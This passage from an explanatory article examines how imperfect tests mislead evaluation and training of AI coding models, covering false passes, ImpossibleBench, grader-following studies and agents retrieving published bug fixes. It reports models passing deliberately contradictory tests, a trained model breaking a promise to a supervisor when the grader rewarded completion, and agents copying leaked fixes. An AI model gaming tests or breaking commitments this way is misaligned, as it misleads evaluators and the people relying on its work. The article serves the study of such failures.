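The overall rates rose by only three or four points because the 22 new patches joined a much larger group that had already passed. About six in ten of the new patches failed. Harder tasks probably explain some of that difference, since repair took place only where the first attempt had failed.

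In one task, Django's administration pages displayed JSON data with the wrong quotation marks. The repaired patch passed the generated test, which checked one simple value. The withheld tests included a value that cannot be converted to JSON. Django should display such a value unchanged, but the patch showed an empty placeholder.

Repair also produced a net gain of only five tasks. Eight of Claude's 22 new patches passed the withheld tests, but for one of those tasks the original patch had passed too, and on two other tasks repair turned a correct patch into a wrong one.

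When the model could not see the generated test and was told only whether its patch had passed, between 57% and 72% of the newly passing patches still failed the withheld tests. Ahmed and colleagues also repaired patches against the benchmark's own new tests, which a developer would not normally have. Of the patches that then passed, 5.8% of Claude's and 11.3% of GPT-4o's broke existing features.

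### Training on test results

In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes many programs, a grader such as a test suite scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write the kinds of program that scored well. Suppose a model writes candidate A 30% of the time, B 20% and C 50%, and the grader is the original pair of tests, which B passes. B and C are both wrong, and B makes up 2/7 of the wrong programs, so α, the share of wrong programs that pass, is 29%.

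Now suppose training eliminates C and leaves the ratio of A to B unchanged. The model then writes A 60% of the time and B 40%. The true success rate has doubled, but the pass rate has risen to 100%, and so has α, because the only wrong programs left are those the tests miss. An evaluator who put the old α into the correction formula would conclude that every program was correct.

Random errors in the tests are less harmful. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained the model Qwen3 8B on MBPP while reversing some test results at random. Each reversal applied to a whole group of programs that were compared with each other during training. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the final score stayed within one percentage point of the score without errors, though the confidence intervals are consistent with losses of about four points.

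If a share *e* of groups is reversed, most updates still push the model in the right direction, but the average push is 1 − 2*e* times its normal strength, or 0.6 times when *e* is 20%. This factor is Youden's J (1 − α − β) with both error rates equal to *e*. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) also uses J to describe faulty tests in training. According to Plesner and colleagues, the paper predicts that errors mainly slow learning as long as the tests remain informative.

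Candidate B's error is different because B always passes tests without repeated values, so the error never averages out. Plesner and colleagues did not model such persistent blind spots. Zhang (2026) studied them directly in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP tasks. One version received rewards from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from about 105 extra tests per task.

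The weaker tests inflated the measured reward by 8.37 percentage points, with no matching gain on new tasks. They also did little damage, since the version trained on the larger suite finished only 0.20 points ahead on new tasks. The data ruled out a lead of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence.

Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. About 48% failed because of real mistakes, not quirks in the larger suite. The untrained model already made the same mistakes, and they did not become more common during training. The weak tests therefore seem to have rewarded existing errors without teaching the model to exploit gaps in the tests.

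The result covers small models, short tasks and 400 training steps, although a follow-up twice as long also found no growth. Zhang cites experiments in arithmetic where systematic false acceptance did much more harm and sometimes made training collapse. The study also suggests a simple check for identifying risky tasks before training. Zhang generated 16 programs per task and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Tasks with more of these programs tended to have more false passes rewarded during training (a rank correlation of 0.80).

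### When the grader and the specification disagree

A model that aims to satisfy the tests and one that aims to satisfy the specification write equally good code when the tests and the specification agree. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing benchmark tasks to contradict the description. For example, a test might expect 3 for the input `[1, 2, 3]` when the description calls for 2. They told the models to follow the description, so any program that passes is wrong.

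GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected result was altered, and 54% of those with two contradictory tests. On short LiveCodeBench problems with one altered result, it passed only 2.9%. The models could see the tests and submit up to ten times, so these rates may not apply to benchmarks that hide their tests. The rates also depend on the instructions. Stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% on LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests. Letting GPT-5 stop and report a faulty task lowered its rate from 54% to 9% on the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, but the same option lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

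Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, investigated whether training makes models more responsive to the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one coding style and users who preferred another, while the other copy's documents swapped those preferences. If the code changes between the two copies to match the grader's supposed preference, the model is following the grader.

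Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions of the model followed the grader more. When the documents described two parties other than the grader, the results changed little over the run. A separate test made the model choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and completing its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% when the described grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

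The trend varied between evaluations, and all the versions came from one run without safety training, so released models may behave differently. But a model that optimizes for the grader will produce more of the errors that the tests accept, if it can identify them. In that case, α would rise during training even if the tests stayed the same.

### Looking up the published fix

Code can also be correct without the model having worked out the solution. The benchmark SWE-Bench Pro uses bugs that developers have already fixed in public. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, at the code editor company Cursor, used an AI agent to review 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 Max. The agent concluded that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the known fix. Jain then reran the benchmark without access to the project's history or the internet, except for package registries.

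| Model | Usual environment | Sealed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

The score of an older model, Opus 4.6, changed by less than one point, so sealing the environment does not seem to make the tasks themselves much harder. The size of the gap also depended on the prompt.

Opus 4.8 looked up the published fix in 63% of its successes, which account for about 55 of its 87.1 points. Without access to the fixes, its score fell by only 14.1 points, so it could evidently solve most of those tasks on its own. The 63% therefore overstates the share of successes that depended on retrieval.

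Dan and colleagues report a similar result from SWE-Bench Pro Verified, another revision of the benchmark. When its makers blocked leaks of the solution, 186 of one model's passes became failures, while 15 of its failures became passes.

A copied fix is usually correct and should pass the tests, but the score then poorly predicts how the model will do on a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

Training can reinforce a model's use of exposed solutions. In an early run described in *Maco-RL* (2026), the model used them in 12.33% of all its attempts on one set of tasks, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. The researchers then removed the leaks they had found.

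### The same effect on the name check

Selection weakens the name check too. Two of the four original candidates, B and C, are wrong. Of those two, only B passes the name check, so the check's α is 1/2. If a tool lets the model write only names that exist, C might call `nlargest` instead of the invented `nth_largest`. C would still be wrong, but it would now pass, and α would be 1. Every program would be hallucination-free, so the check could no longer distinguish correct programs from wrong ones.

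PackMonitor, which restricts package names in this way, left the HumanEval pass rates of all five models unchanged. It acts only on installation commands, which HumanEval solutions do not need. Liu and colleagues, who built it, note that a package that exists may still be incompatible with the code.

Training a model to avoid invented names can do more damage. Liu and colleagues compared PackMonitor with earlier versions of two models that other researchers had trained on examples without invented packages.

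| Model | Invented packages, before and after training | HumanEval pass rate, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 16.14% → 2.66% | 72.6% → 45.7% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 26.28% → 10.27% | 18.3% → 4.3% |

An evaluator who looked only at the names would have preferred the trained versions, although both had become much worse at writing programs.

### Remedies and their costs

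The most direct remedy is to withhold some tests until the developer has chosen a program. Suppose a second suite also accepts 5% of wrong programs, independently of the first. On the unsolvable task at the start of this section, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 attempts passes the first suite. Running the second suite once, on that program, cuts the chance of accepting a wrong program to 4.6%. If the developer instead runs both suites on every attempt until a program passes both, the chance is 12%. In practice, two suites often miss the same inputs, so both figures would be higher.

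Withholding tests also deprives the model of useful feedback. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the pass rate on impossible tasks fell to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the ordinary ones. If whole tasks are withheld, outside researchers cannot inspect them for faults like those they found in SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks. Scale Labs keeps back 858 of that benchmark's tasks and has another 276 from 18 private codebases.

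Adding tests leaves fewer ways for incorrect code to pass. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), generated tests lowered the false acceptance rate on 120 of 257 problems, though tests that are wrong or too slow can reject correct programs.

Fresh tasks keep models from relying on fixes they saw in training, but only until the solutions become public. They also introduce new faults, as OpenAI found with SWE-Bench Pro. Repairs are slow and may be incomplete. According to *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), the repair behind SWE-Bench Pro V2 took 404 hours, and the tests still accepted a wrong patch on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

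A sealed environment lets evaluators keep using old tasks, but it removes resources that programmers often use, such as documentation and the project's history. An agent that uses these well gets no credit for it in a sealed test. Jain therefore recommends that evaluators decide which abilities they want to measure before restricting access, and describe the restrictions when they report the score.
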